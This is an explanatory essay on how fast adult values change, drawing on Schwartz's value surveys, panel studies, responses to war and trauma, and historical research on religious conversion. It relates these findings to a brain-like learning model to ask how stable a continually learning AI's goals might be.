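# Abrupt value change in adults through conversion, radicalization and brain injury, and what it implies for brain-like AI

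## Values, desires and how a brain-like learner acquires them

Abrupt value change is a shift over days or months in what an adult values or wants, when a shift that large would ordinarily take the same person years. People report such shifts after religious conversions, after traumas and on joining violent movements. Doctors describe others in patients whose brains have been altered by a tumour, an injury, a drug or an implanted electrode. Whether a change counts as abrupt depends on how quickly the person's values ordinarily change and on how often they are measured. With a survey repeated every two years, researchers cannot distinguish an overnight conversion from an eighteen-month drift.

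The topic also matters to some artificial intelligence researchers, who think engineers may one day build a brain-like learner, an AI that uses the brain's principles of learning and motivation and never stops learning. No such system exists. Human adults are the closest thing to it that can report on their own wants, so converts and neurological patients might be evidence about how stable such a machine's goals would be.

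### One person, five possible changes

In a hypothetical case, Marta, a 48-year-old hospital accountant, gives a tenth of her salary to a children's charity for twenty years, until one spring the payments stop.

Marta's values may have changed. According to *Psychology and Value*, most psychologists take values to be abstract goals that hold across situations. So if Marta now cares less about other people's welfare and more about status, there should be other signs besides the missing donation. She would also be harder on her staff, quicker to drop a friend in trouble, and keener on promotion.

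She may instead have acquired a desire, a pull towards one particular thing. Suppose she has started to crave slot machines and spends the money on them. She may still rank helping children as highly as she always did, and be ashamed of herself.

A new belief could also change where Marta donates. She reads an audit showing that the charity spends most of its income on its directors. Her goal stays the same, but next month she gives to a different charity.

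*Individual values and well-being* distinguishes personality traits, which concern what people are like and how they usually behave, from values, which concern what is important to them. If Marta became disorganised, she might let the standing order lapse even if her values had not changed.

Finally, self-control is the capacity to act on one's priorities when something nearer and easier competes with them. In this case, Marta likes shopping as much as she always has, but she no longer stops herself. She spends the money on payday and regrets it by the weekend.

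In all five cases the payments to the children's charity stop, so that fact alone cannot tell the cases apart. We also need to know how she chooses when money isn't involved, whether she stands by the new behaviour, and whether a corrected fact or a reminder brings the old behaviour back. The long argument over Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through the front of the brain in 1848, depends on this kind of evidence, most of which nobody collected.

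The distinctions between values, traits and beliefs are not perfectly sharp. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* notes that values and traits are about equally heritable, that both are fairly stable in adults, and that kind people tend to value kindness. Some researchers regard values as surface expressions of traits. They can point to studies in which traits predicted later values better than values predicted later traits. This evidence supports their view, but a correlation still allows for Marta to become disorganised without caring any less. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, classes values themselves as beliefs tied to emotion. It is still worth reserving the word "belief" for a person's picture of how things are, because an audit can correct that picture but cannot by itself correct a goal.

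### Schwartz's ten values and the questionnaires

The list of values that researchers use most is a set of ten from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality measures, found it in 34 articles, more than twice as many as any alternative. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles. The ten values follow from biological needs, the requirements of cooperation and what groups must do to survive.

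| Value | Central goal | Side of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | One's own pleasure | Openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
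| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of whatever would upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

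The values form a circle because an act that serves one value also affects others. Going to church, for example, may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Values that the same acts tend to serve are adjacent, and values that conflict are opposite each other. Analyses of 210 samples from 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents, supported the ten categories. In this theory, the order of priority among the values at stake guides a choice, so two people can consider all ten important and still differ sharply.

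Schwartz built two questionnaires. In the older one, people rate 56 abstract items, such as social justice, as guiding principles in their lives. In the newer one, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read portraits that each describe a person in a sentence or two, without mentioning values. One portrait, for example, is of someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things. For each portrait, they answer the question "How much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The version for the European Social Survey takes five or six minutes and has 21 portraits. Three are for universalism and two are for each of the other values, as the table of items in *Beyond stone and timber* shows.

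Some people give high ratings to everything. To correct for this, researchers often subtract each person's average answer from their score on each value, so a positive number means that the value is more important to them than their other values are on average. This correction is sensible, but it can make values appear to change when the answers about them haven't. Suppose Marta joins a strict church, and her two answers on tradition go from 2 to 6 while her answers to the other nineteen portraits stay the same. Her average rises by 8/21, or about 0.38, so her corrected score on every other value falls by 0.38. A researcher would record a drop in benevolence even though her answers about benevolence had not changed.

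The short form is also imprecise for tracking one individual. When Israeli students filled in both questionnaires, their two scores for security correlated at 0.67, but their scores for tradition at only 0.50 and for conformity at 0.44. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that studies of the 21-portrait version across countries could separate only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring ones. A later version with 57 portraits splits the ten values into nineteen. Its internal consistency, the degree to which the items for one value agree with each other (1 would be perfect), ranged from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for concern for nature in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*. A jump in one person's tradition score may therefore be noise, though the same jump in the average score of two hundred converts would be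 much less likely to be.

People may also claim values they do not hold. Schwartz answers that reported priorities correlate with voting, choice of medical specialty and religious observance, and that in Finland and Israel people who were keen to look good did not rate values as more important. This is fair evidence that settled adults mean what they report. New converts are harder to judge because they have just learned which answers their new community approves of.

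### A learner and a teacher in one brain

Questionnaires measure what people value but don't show how the brain acquires those values. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, proposed an explanation in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts with revisions through 2026. His explanation divides the brain into two parts.

The learning subsystem consists of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which make up more than 90% of the brain by volume. The second post, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, argues that these parts start out empty, meaning that their early outputs are no more useful to the infant than random ones. This differs from a blank slate because genes supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which each region learns, leaving only the content to come from experience.

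The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It runs reflexes and drives, and sends signals to the learning subsystem about what is going well or badly. The third post, *Two subsystems*, gives the example of a squirrel and a human with roughly similar learning machinery. The squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards gaining social status, so the two animals learn very different behavior.

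The world-model is the learner's acquired picture of how things are and what leads to what. Marta's includes her hospital, the idea of debt and a charity with a bank account. The reward function is the built-in rule that scores what is happening as good or bad, such as sweetness, pain, warmth and perhaps a friendly face. The value function is a learned estimate of how good a thought, plan or situation is, and it gives a score before anything has happened. When Marta considers giving money and the idea feels right, that feeling is roughly what the value function contributes. Philosophers and psychologists often call it valence, and Carruthers observes in *On Valence* that researchers increasingly regard it as the common currency of intuitive decisions.

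Despite the name, a "value function" is not a value in Schwartz's sense. Plausibly, a desire corresponds to a high score from the value function for something specific, such as a slot machine, while a value corresponds to a high score for a general idea, such as "helping the people around me", which raises the score of every plan that includes it. This is an interpretation, since no questionnaire measures those scores directly.

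The steering subsystem has no concept of a charity or a debt, so the theory has to explain how it can reward anything to do with them. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of small predictors, each of which learns to forecast a particular steering signal from whatever the person is thinking. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, explaining the proposal in the magazine Asterisk, gives the example of the shame of making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The brain has no innate representation of "scientist", but a predictor can learn which thoughts tend to precede the innate reaction, and then the thought alone will trigger it. Byrnes argues that, by this kind of path, all human desires, including compassion and the wish for justice, come directly or indirectly from the reward function.

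The process that teaches a child what to like continues throughout adulthood, so what a person likes can change at any age.

This account is one researcher's synthesis, and Marblestone, who finds it persuasive, calls it "far from validated in its details". It has some support among neuroscientists. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) adopts the same two-part division to explain a surprising finding from recent atlases of the mouse brain, that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain far more distinct types of neuron than the much larger cortex. This pattern is expected if evolution built many special-purpose circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem but copied a general-purpose learner across the cortex. It does not establish that the cortex starts out useless. The two endorsements are also not independent, since Marblestone commented on drafts of Byrnes's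 series and cites earlier work from Chen's group as support.

The sharpest dispute is over the claim that the cortex starts out empty. Byrnes expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules, and from cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum. Evidence from newborns has not settled the question. Some newborns stick out their tongues at an adult doing the same, and researchers have argued for decades over whether they are imitating the adult or respond that way to anything interesting, including flashing lights and music. Neuroscientists also disagree about how far all regions of the cortex run the same algorithm. The link between dopamine and learning is better supported. The activity of some dopamine neurons resembles a reward-prediction error, which is the difference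 between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected.

For abrupt value change, the exact boundary between the subsystems matters less than the weaker claim that adults have learned estimates of what is worth wanting and partly innate signals keep retraining those estimates. An evolutionary psychologist could accept this weaker claim.

### The simplest update rule

The simplest version of such retraining fits on one line:

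V becomes V + a(r − V)

V is the current estimate of how good something is, r is the reward that arrives, and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error. If the reward matches the estimate, the error is zero and V doesn't change.

Suppose a friend takes Marta to the weekly meetings of a new congregation. She expects little, so V starts at 2 on an arbitrary scale. The members welcome her warmly, and each meeting is actually worth 10 to her. Let a be 0.25.

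| Evening | V before | Error (r − V) | V after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6.625 |

The first step is the largest because the surprise is largest then, and each evening closes a quarter of the remaining gap. With a at 0.05, the same three evenings would take her only to 3.14, and closing half the gap would take fourteen weeks instead of three. The same rule can therefore produce a change that looks sudden or slow, depending on the value of a.

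Behaviour can change abruptly even when the estimated value behind it changes gradually. Suppose Marta values her usual evening at home at 5. After the first meeting, her estimate of a meeting's value, V, is 4, so she would rather stay in. After the second, V is 5.5, and she goes of her own accord. Her family sees her go from having no interest in religion to refusing to miss a meeting within a week.

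The rule doesn't make the change permanent. If the evenings go back to being worth 2, V moves back toward 2 at the same rate, provided she keeps attending. If she stops going, she gets no new rewards and the estimate stays where it was. Real brains are more complicated, with many estimates at once and rewards that depend on mood and company, but the example shows that a very simple learning rule can produce a fast change.

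### Three routes to a new want

A person's wants can change because their world-model changes. After the audit of Marta's charity, her score for helping children stays the same, but her world-model no longer connects that charity with any children helped. She can lose the wish to give to it in the time it takes to read a page. Information is very effective at redirecting existing wants, but it seems much less effective at creating a want from nothing, since nobody becomes addicted to cocaine by reading about it.

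New rewards can retrain the value function, as those from the congregation did. This takes repeated experience, or a few experiences with very large errors. It happens slowly in ordinary life. Schwartz reports that people in jobs that allow freedom of choice come to value self-direction more, and that people generally give more importance to values they can easily attain and less to those that circumstances block. Power and security are exceptions, because people value them more when deprived of them. The update rule alone would not produce this pattern, but a steering subsystem might, if deprivation made it increase the reward r itself. Byrnes describes hunger this way, as a state in which the brainstem and hypothalamus begin to reward the cortex for getting food.

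The remaining route is a change in the machinery, which can happen without damage. Chen and Macosko name puberty, body fat and social dominance as triggers that alter the relative strength of innate drives. They also cite case studies in which electrical stimulation of the human midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. A lesion, meaning an area of the brain damaged by injury, tumour, stroke, surgery or disease, could in principle alter the rewards, the learning rate or the stored estimates. It could also weaken only the patient's self-control and leave their values intact.

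The routes can overlap. A drug that makes gambling more rewarding acts on the machinery, but each rewarded bet also retrains the value function, and what the person learned on the drug may take time to unlearn after the last dose.

### What it would mean to predict a change

Predicting a value change means predicting who will change, when, in which direction and by how much. A forecaster can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. For example, a demographer may know roughly how many people in a city will convert next year without being able to name any of them. A surgeon may know exactly which patient will lose part of the frontal lobe, and when, but have little idea what that patient will want afterwards.

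In the congregation example, we could calculate all four answers because we had V, r, a and the dates of the meetings. Nobody has those numbers for a living person. Biographers can usually estimate them roughly afterwards from how things turned out, so a change can look inevitable in a biography even though nobody could have predicted it.

Schwartz's circle helps somewhat in predicting which values will rise or fall together. If Marta's tradition score rises, her conformity and security scores should rise too, and her self-direction and stimulation scores should fall. But the circle comes mainly from comparing different people at one time, so it may not describe how one person's values change. The correction for average answers would also produce part of the expected fall on its own. And the circle doesn't predict which value will change first.

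## How stable adult values are, and what trauma does to them

The evidence on how fast adult values ordinarily change comes from panel surveys, in which the same people answer the same questions every year or every few years. Researchers report mean-level change, which is the shift in the group's average, and rank-order stability, which is the correlation between people's earlier and later scores. A correlation of 1 means everyone has kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 means the earlier ranking doesn't help predict the later one.

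A group's average can stay the same while its members change a lot. Suppose Marta scores 3 on tradition and her brother scores 5, and five years later they have swapped scores. Their average is still 4. If each had gained a point instead, the average would have risen and their ranking would have stayed the same.

### Ordinary years

On average, adults' values change slowly. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years and found that their value priorities were highly stable. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed 242 German peace activists and sympathisers from 1999, when they were 28 on average, until 2017. The largest shift was in conservation (security, conformity and tradition), which rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to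 8 over those eighteen years. Openness to change fell by about 0.2 points when the participants were in their thirties, then returned to its starting level.

Young adults' values change more than older adults' do. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, analysed the answers of 1,599 Dutch people who completed the same survey seven times between 2008 and 2020. Among the youngest, who were 21 on average at the start, the importance of stimulation fell by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. The generation born before 1946 hardly changed. However, the youngest group had only 106 people, and a single item measured stimulation.

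Major life transitions do not seem to change adult values much. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer, 2019) reviewed studies of 25 adult samples and found moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing events. The average changes were small and rarely went in the direction theory predicted. This may be partly because people choose transitions that suit them. If people who join the police already care more about security than their friends do, there is less for training to change.

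The correlations vary more than the averages. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) summarises the shorter studies. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) reports an eight-year study of people in their twenties.

| Source | People | Time between measurements | Average correlation |
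|---|---|---|---|
| Smallenbroek and Stanciu | Earlier studies | Six weeks | 0.75 |
| Smallenbroek and Stanciu | Earlier studies | One to two years | 0.56 |
| *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* | 2,875 Australians | Two years | 0.55 |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues | 242 German activists | Three and a half years | 0.48 to 0.69, depending on value and wave |
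| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 people aged 20 to 28 | Four years | 0.69, then 0.77 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people | One to three years | 0.53 |
| Leijen and colleagues | The same people | Twelve years | 0.44 |

### How much of the movement is noise

Most of the difference between people's answers in consecutive rounds of a Dutch survey must be noise, from people who misread an item or answered on a bad day. The correlation from one round to the next was 0.53. If all the change were real and each round's change were independent of the last, the correlation after six rounds would be 0.53 to the sixth power, or about 0.02, but the actual correlation over those twelve years was 0.44.

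A rough model separates the noise from the change. Let c be the correlation we would get if nobody's values changed at all, and let s be the correlation between people's true values one year and the next. After t years, the observed correlation is then:

r(t) = c × sᵗ

The Dutch correlations over one year (0.532) and over twelve (0.441) give a c of about 0.54 and an s of about 0.98. On these numbers, people's true values would still correlate at about 0.8 after twelve years, which is very stable. This may overstate stability in the general population, because the study kept only people who answered all seven surveys. The model also treats real changes that reverse within a few months as noise. If Marta became devout in March and lost interest by August, an annual survey might miss the episode.

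In the German data, a jump in one person's score can easily be noise. The activists' conservation scores had a standard deviation of 1.29, and scores from neighbouring waves correlated at about 0.63, so the difference between one person's two scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 7% of people would appear to move two points or more between waves in ordinary life. The average change across two hundred converts would have a standard error under 0.1, so a shift of even half a point would stand out.

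Adult values also look stable to other people, which suggests that stable self-reports don't just reflect people repeating a flattering story about themselves. In *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, Dobewall and Aavik (2016) asked people to describe the values of someone they knew. Over three years, these descriptions were as stable as people's descriptions of themselves. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an acquaintance can be slow to notice a change.

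### Which values move

The values people care about most are also the most stable. In the Australian panel, *A Fundamental Difference* estimated the two-year correlation for tradition at 0.90 around the 80th percentile of importance and only 0.37 around the 20th. For wealth, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.25. Personality traits showed no such pattern. The difference might arise because people choose almost at random among values that matter little to them. The researchers argue that random choice would produce a sharp drop in stability below the few top values, whereas the decline was steady. They may be right, but random choice could also become gradually more common as values matter less, which would produce the same steady decline.

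If the pattern is real, someone indifferent to tradition has more room to move on it than someone devoted to it.

Values also tend to change together. In *The structure of intraindividual value change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) used four longitudinal studies to test whether Schwartz's circle describes how values change within people. When one value became more important to someone, neighbouring values on the circle rose slightly and opposing ones fell. The circle is therefore more useful for forecasting when we already know which value is changing.

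### What twins show

Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings, genes should explain any greater resemblance between identical twins. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religiousness* (Koenig, McGue and colleagues, 2005) compared 169 identical and 104 fraternal pairs of adult male twins. Current religiousness correlated at 0.62 in identical pairs and 0.42 in fraternal pairs. Doubling the gap gives a quick heritability estimate of 40%. The study's fuller model estimated that genes explained 44% of the variation in religiousness and that surroundings the twins shared, such as their parents' home, explained another 18%.

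The same men also rated how religious they had been as adolescents. For those ratings, genes explained only 12% of the differences and shared surroundings 56%. Families apparently have more influence on how religious their children are before they leave home than after. The adolescent ratings rely on memory, however, so they may partly reflect what brothers agree about their childhood.

Values in general are probably about as heritable as personality traits, for which twin studies usually estimate heritability at 40 to 50%. Estimates for a single value are often lower, partly because short questionnaires are noisy, and in twin models that noise adds to the estimated effect of the environment.

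The 44% heritability figure describes why men in a particular population differ in religiousness, not how fixed any one man's religiousness is. It could stay the same if everyone became more devout at once, and one person could still change suddenly. Genes might make some people more responsive to a preacher or a crisis, and that would count as inherited in a twin study. The identical twins' correlation was only 0.62, so two men with the same genes can still end up with different faiths.

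### Wars, attacks and the pandemic

If a frightening event makes people value safety more, conservation values should rise afterwards and openness to change should fall. *Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident* (Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova, 2006) compared the values of Finnish adolescents and students before and after the attacks of September 2001. Security was more important afterwards and stimulation less so, even though the attacks took place thousands of kilometres away.

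*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies and reported a much larger figure, a change in conservation values of 0.94 standard deviations after war or terrorism (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.25). This probably doesn't mean that conservation rose by that much. The analysis tested whether values changed without predicting a direction, and its averages are positive for all four sides of the circle, including sides that should move in opposite directions. The averages therefore look like amounts of change with the plus and minus signs removed. Such averages are above zero even when there has been no real change, because noise can't cancel out. When only time had passed, the changes were still 0.28 to 0.46. The war figure is also based on just three samples, and some of the participants were children.

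Individual studies give a better idea of the direction of change. Daniel, Fortuna and colleagues (2013), in *Early Adolescents' Value Development at War Time*, questioned 39 Israeli adolescents four times during the 2006 war with Lebanon, while their town was under bombardment. Tradition, power and security became more important to them, but conformity became less important, even though it is next to tradition and security on the circle. The sample was small, and the first questionnaire came after the war had begun.

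*Value changes during war* (2025) had a proper baseline, since it surveyed 600 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35 several weeks before Hamas's attack in October 2023 and again eight months later. Security of society and power over others had become more important to them, while achievement and freedom of action had become less important. Among people who felt more personally threatened, the importance of power rose more and concern for all people fell more. Values that had been more important before the war changed less. This fits the Australian pattern, but unusually high scores tend to fall back on a second measurement anyway. The war was still going on at the second survey, so the results cannot show whether the shifts lasted.

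The direction of value change can also depend on a person's politics. In *Understanding the effects of armed conflicts from a terror management perspective*, Naveh-Kedem and Sverdlik studied 105 Israelis around the time of a large military operation and found that universalism changed differently on the left and on the right. An average across both groups could hide this difference.

The hardest test of whether adult values are stable comes from Ukraine. The European Social Survey interviewed Ukrainians in January and February 2022, just before Russia's full-scale invasion, and again between April and June 2024 (Verdoes, 2026, *What Are the Consequences of the Russian Invasion on Ukrainian Society?*). *Nothing Ever Happened?* compared these rounds and added a panel that followed the same individuals. On average, most values were about as important to Ukrainians in 2024 as before the invasion.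 Trust in the country's institutions jumped in 2022, but most of that increase had disappeared by late 2024.

Individual Ukrainians, however, seemed to change a great deal. Their attitudes before the war poorly predicted their attitudes during it, and roughly equal shares had risen and fallen. The researchers take this as evidence that people respond to a catastrophe in different ways. They may well be right, but noisy questions also produce equal numbers of rises and falls, as the peacetime Dutch figures suggest. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how much answers to the same questions changed over two years of peace. The national comparison is also weakened because millions of people had left the country by 2024.

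The pandemic produced smaller shifts. *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) compared Australian adults' values before the pandemic and in its early months, and found that conservation rose and openness to change fell. In Russia, four surveys between 2020 and 2022 found mostly short-lived changes. Conformity fell slightly at the start, the opposite of what a simple theory of threat predicts.

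### What people say trauma did to them

Survivors often describe much larger changes than these. Psychologists use the term post-traumatic growth for positive change that comes from struggling with trauma. In the standard questionnaire, by Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun, people rate how much each of 21 changes happened to them as a result of their crisis. The changes cover relationships, new possibilities, personal strength, spirituality and appreciation of life. One item is about changed priorities, which comes close to a direct question about values.

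This is a difficult question. Suppose Marta survived a car crash. To answer, she would have to remember how much her friends mattered to her before it, judge how much they matter now, and decide how much of the difference the crash caused. She may find it easier to ask herself instead whether a crash is the sort of thing that changes people.

Frazier, Tennen and colleagues (2009), in *Does Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth Reflect Genuine Positive Change?*, compared the growth people reported after trauma with measurements taken before and after it. Students rated their relationships, sense of meaning, religious commitment and similar matters twice, about two months apart, and 122 of them went through a traumatic event in between. The growth these students reported was generally unrelated to the change in their ratings. Students who reported more growth had become more distressed, while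 those whose ratings had improved had become less distressed. Students who reported more growth also tended to try to see the event in a positive light, which suggests that reporting growth is partly a way of coping.

Slower growth could have come after the two months, but the students were already reporting growth at the second measurement, so the mismatch still counts against their reports. *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2019) pooled more than a hundred longitudinal studies of major life events. Self-esteem, relationships and the sense of mastery tended to improve after both bad events and good ones. Meaning and spirituality did not tend to improve after either. In most studies with a comparison group, people who had not been through the event changed about as much.

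Reports of religious change after the October 2023 attack need the same caution. Religion News Service's *After Oct 7 young Israelis religious and spiritual lives changed* (2025) reports research in which about a quarter of young Israelis said they had become more religious and a third more spiritual, while one in seven had turned away from religion. These answers are good evidence of how young Israelis understand their lives since the attack, but weaker evidence of how much their religiousness changed. Converts' descriptions of their former selves have the same limitation.

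### Automatic and effortful change

Bardi and Goodwin (2011), in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, suggest why some experiences might change values and others don't. They distinguish an automatic route from an effortful one. On the automatic route, a person's surroundings keep bringing a value to mind, the person acts on it, and the value grows stronger with use. If Marta moved to a hospital where colleagues talked constantly about rankings and bonuses, achievement might come to matter more to her without her deciding that it should. On the effortful route, she would reflect, perhaps after an argument with her daughter, and conclude that she had been giving too much of her life to work.

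They name five things that can start change. Priming, which brings a value to mind without the person noticing, works automatically, and direct persuasion works through effort. Adapting to new circumstances, identifying with a group and wanting to be consistent can work either way. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar division between unconscious and conscious routes to classify experiments that try to change values. Such experiments can produce measurable shifts, but Pop and David note that too few researchers have checked how long the new priorities last.

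The automatic route resembles the update rule in which each rewarding evening at a congregation raised Marta's estimate of how rewarding the next would be. Both imply that one shocking day should matter less than months in new surroundings, and that a shift should fade if the surroundings return to normal. The brief rise in Ukrainians' trust and the short-lived shifts in Russia fit these predictions reasonably well. Ukrainians' values are harder to explain, because by 2024 people had lived with daily reminders of danger for two years, yet most of those values had not changed on average.

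## Whether sudden religious conversions are sudden

Some converts date their change to the minute, which is puzzling if months in new surroundings change values more than one shocking day does. *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, a set of lectures from 1901 and 1902 by the American psychologist William James (1917), reprints one such account. An Oxford graduate of thirty-three reported that he was converted at three o'clock in the afternoon on 13 July 1886. He had not entered his father's church for eight years, and he sometimes stayed drunk for a week. A friend had sent him a religious book and asked what he thought of it as literature. While he was reading it in his bedroom, one verse of Scripture convinced him that God was there with him.

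The man's values may have changed suddenly that afternoon, or they may have been shifting for years and he noticed only the last step. His account gives some support to both readings. He said that God had not been in his thoughts that day, but he also described years of terrible remorse after drinking bouts and many vows to reform, and he had been sober for nearly a month. The next day he came home drunk from the hayfield. He prayed, and he said he never wanted a drink again. So even by his own account, written almost nine years later, he lost the desire to drink a day after he found his faith.

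### James's undermined building

James thought a mind contains several groups of ideas and aims, and that a person usually acts from one of them, which he called the centre. When a US president goes camping, the cares of office move to the edge and the habits of an outdoorsman take over. If he never went back, he would in practice be a transformed man. In a religious conversion, religious ideas that had been at the edge move to the centre and stay there. Aims that guide most of what a person does are close to values in Schwartz's sense, so James was describing a change of values as well as beliefs.

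James explained the timing by comparing the mind to a building. Experience and age gradually weaken its supports, but habit keeps it standing until a new perception or an emotional shock brings it down. The person's ideas then settle into a more stable arrangement. The person may not notice the weakening. The French philosopher Théodore Jouffroy wrote that he had stopped being a Christian long before he knew it, and that he would have taken the suggestion as slander.

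The two readings of a sudden conversion are therefore compatible. A person's values could stay the same through a long preparation and then change abruptly, as a building can weaken for years before it collapses. Models of connected beliefs that flip as a whole are a modern version of this idea. But hidden preparation is too easy to assume. If a convert remembers some preparation, that is taken as support for James, and if he remembers none, the preparation is said to have been unconscious. James conceded that psychology could not explain why the shift in a given case came on one day and not another.

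### Who has a striking conversion

Edwin Starbuck, who collected the first large body of statistics on conversion, found that young people in evangelical churches usually converted between the ages of fourteen and seventeen. Their conversions resembled ordinary adolescence, with brooding and a sense of sin followed by relief. The distress before a conversion was much more intense than ordinary adolescent turmoil but lasted only about a fifth as long. Starbuck concluded that revivals compress a change that was coming anyway. This is plausible for teenagers, but it applies less to adults, who have no such change coming.

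Coe (1900), in *The Spiritual Life*, wanted to know why two people with the same upbringing could go to the same revival and only one have a dramatic conversion. He studied 77 people, nearly all students in their early twenties and most raised under Methodist influence. They answered a questionnaire with about two hundred prompts, and Coe interviewed many of them, questioned some of their friends and hypnotised the most important cases he could reach. He counted a change as "striking" if it seemed to the person distinctly different from even rapid growth.

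Of the 24 people who had gone through a striking change, 13 had at some time had hallucinations or automatic movements, such as uncontrollable laughter. Of the 12 who had sought such a change in vain, only one had. If the two groups did not really differ, a gap at least this wide would appear in about one sample in a hundred. However, the comparison is partly circular, because Coe included hallucinations and movements that happened during the conversion itself. He even counted one man's effortless loss of his tobacco habit as an automatic movement. Anyone with a vivid conversion was therefore more likely to be counted both as having changed strikingly and as having had hallucinations or automatic movements.

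The hypnosis results look even clearer. Coe classed people as passive if they went along with his suggestions and added nothing of their own. Among the people he tested who had expected a striking change, 13 of the 14 who had one were passive, while nine of the 12 who did not have one clearly were not. But Coe judged this himself, and he evidently knew who had experienced what. One woman who had had three striking experiences seemed not to be suggestible at all. Then a psychology class discussed pain from an imagined dental operation, and she had a toothache for three or four hours. Coe took this as proof that she was suggestible. He may not have given the same weight to a similar episode in someone who had expected a striking change and not had one.

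Coe thought that someone emotional, prone to automatisms and passively suggestible would convert suddenly if exposed to the right influence, and James agreed that one could "safely predict the result". Coe had not tested this fairly bold prediction, because he examined people after their conversions. The prediction is also about having a striking experience, and a suggestible person might have one at a revival without any lasting change in what they care about. James doubted that anyone could tell converts as a class from other people by their conduct.

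A later theory instead relates the pace of conversion to childhood attachment, the bond between a child and a parent. Psychologists call this bond secure when the child can count on the parent. According to the correspondence hypothesis, securely attached people come to God gradually, modeling the relationship on the bond they have with their parents. According to the compensation hypothesis, insecurely attached people convert suddenly because they are looking for what their parents did not give them. The faith stories of 162 adolescents fitted both hypotheses.

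The researchers then questioned 240 adolescents before and after religious summer camps. Afterwards, 138 reported a gradual conversion, 21 a sudden one and 81 neither. Those who had described a secure attachment before camp were more likely to report a gradual conversion, but insecure attachment did not predict a sudden one. The effects were tiny, since the statistical models accounted for about 1 to 3% of the differences between the adolescents. With only 21 sudden converts, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. But the compensation hypothesis had less support when the researchers measured attachment beforehand than when they inferred it from later accounts.

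The adolescents filled in the second questionnaire on the bus home, usually a day after the final appeal for commitments. They had little time to revise their accounts, but also little time to judge what had happened to them, so the researchers adapted their questions to the camp's own language and did not ask directly whether the change had been sudden. The answers are better evidence of how teenagers classify a religious commitment than of how quickly their values changed.

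### Seven stages, and what is left of them

The best-known account of conversion as a gradual process comes from the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark. They studied early recruits to the Unification Church on the American West Coast and in 1965 described seven conditions that build on one another. In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, Greil and Rudy (1984) compared these conditions with case studies of ten groups, including Hare Krishna, the Mormons and a UFO cult.

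| Condition | Groups that clearly fit, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Lasting, acutely felt tension | 7 |
| A habit of looking to religion for solutions | 6 |
| Seeing oneself as a religious seeker | 6 |
| Meeting the group at a turning point in life | 5 |
| An emotional bond with one or more members | 8 |
| Few or weakened ties outside the group | 6 |
| Intensive contact with members | 9 |

The full sequence fits best where joining means breaking with one's old life and losing respectability. Greil and Rudy think that only the emotional bonds and the intensive contact matter everywhere, and that a convert gradually comes to see the world as their new friends do. The example of Marta and her congregation is close to this.

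The case studies also show that people can join a group and adopt its outlook at different times. Some people committed themselves to Hare Krishna long before they understood or accepted its ideas. Active members of the UFO cult went on doubting its teachings. At Crusade House, a fundamentalist Christian group, only about half the recruits changed their behaviour drastically. So if a woman left home to join a commune, her family would date her conversion to that day, though her values might change a year later, or never.

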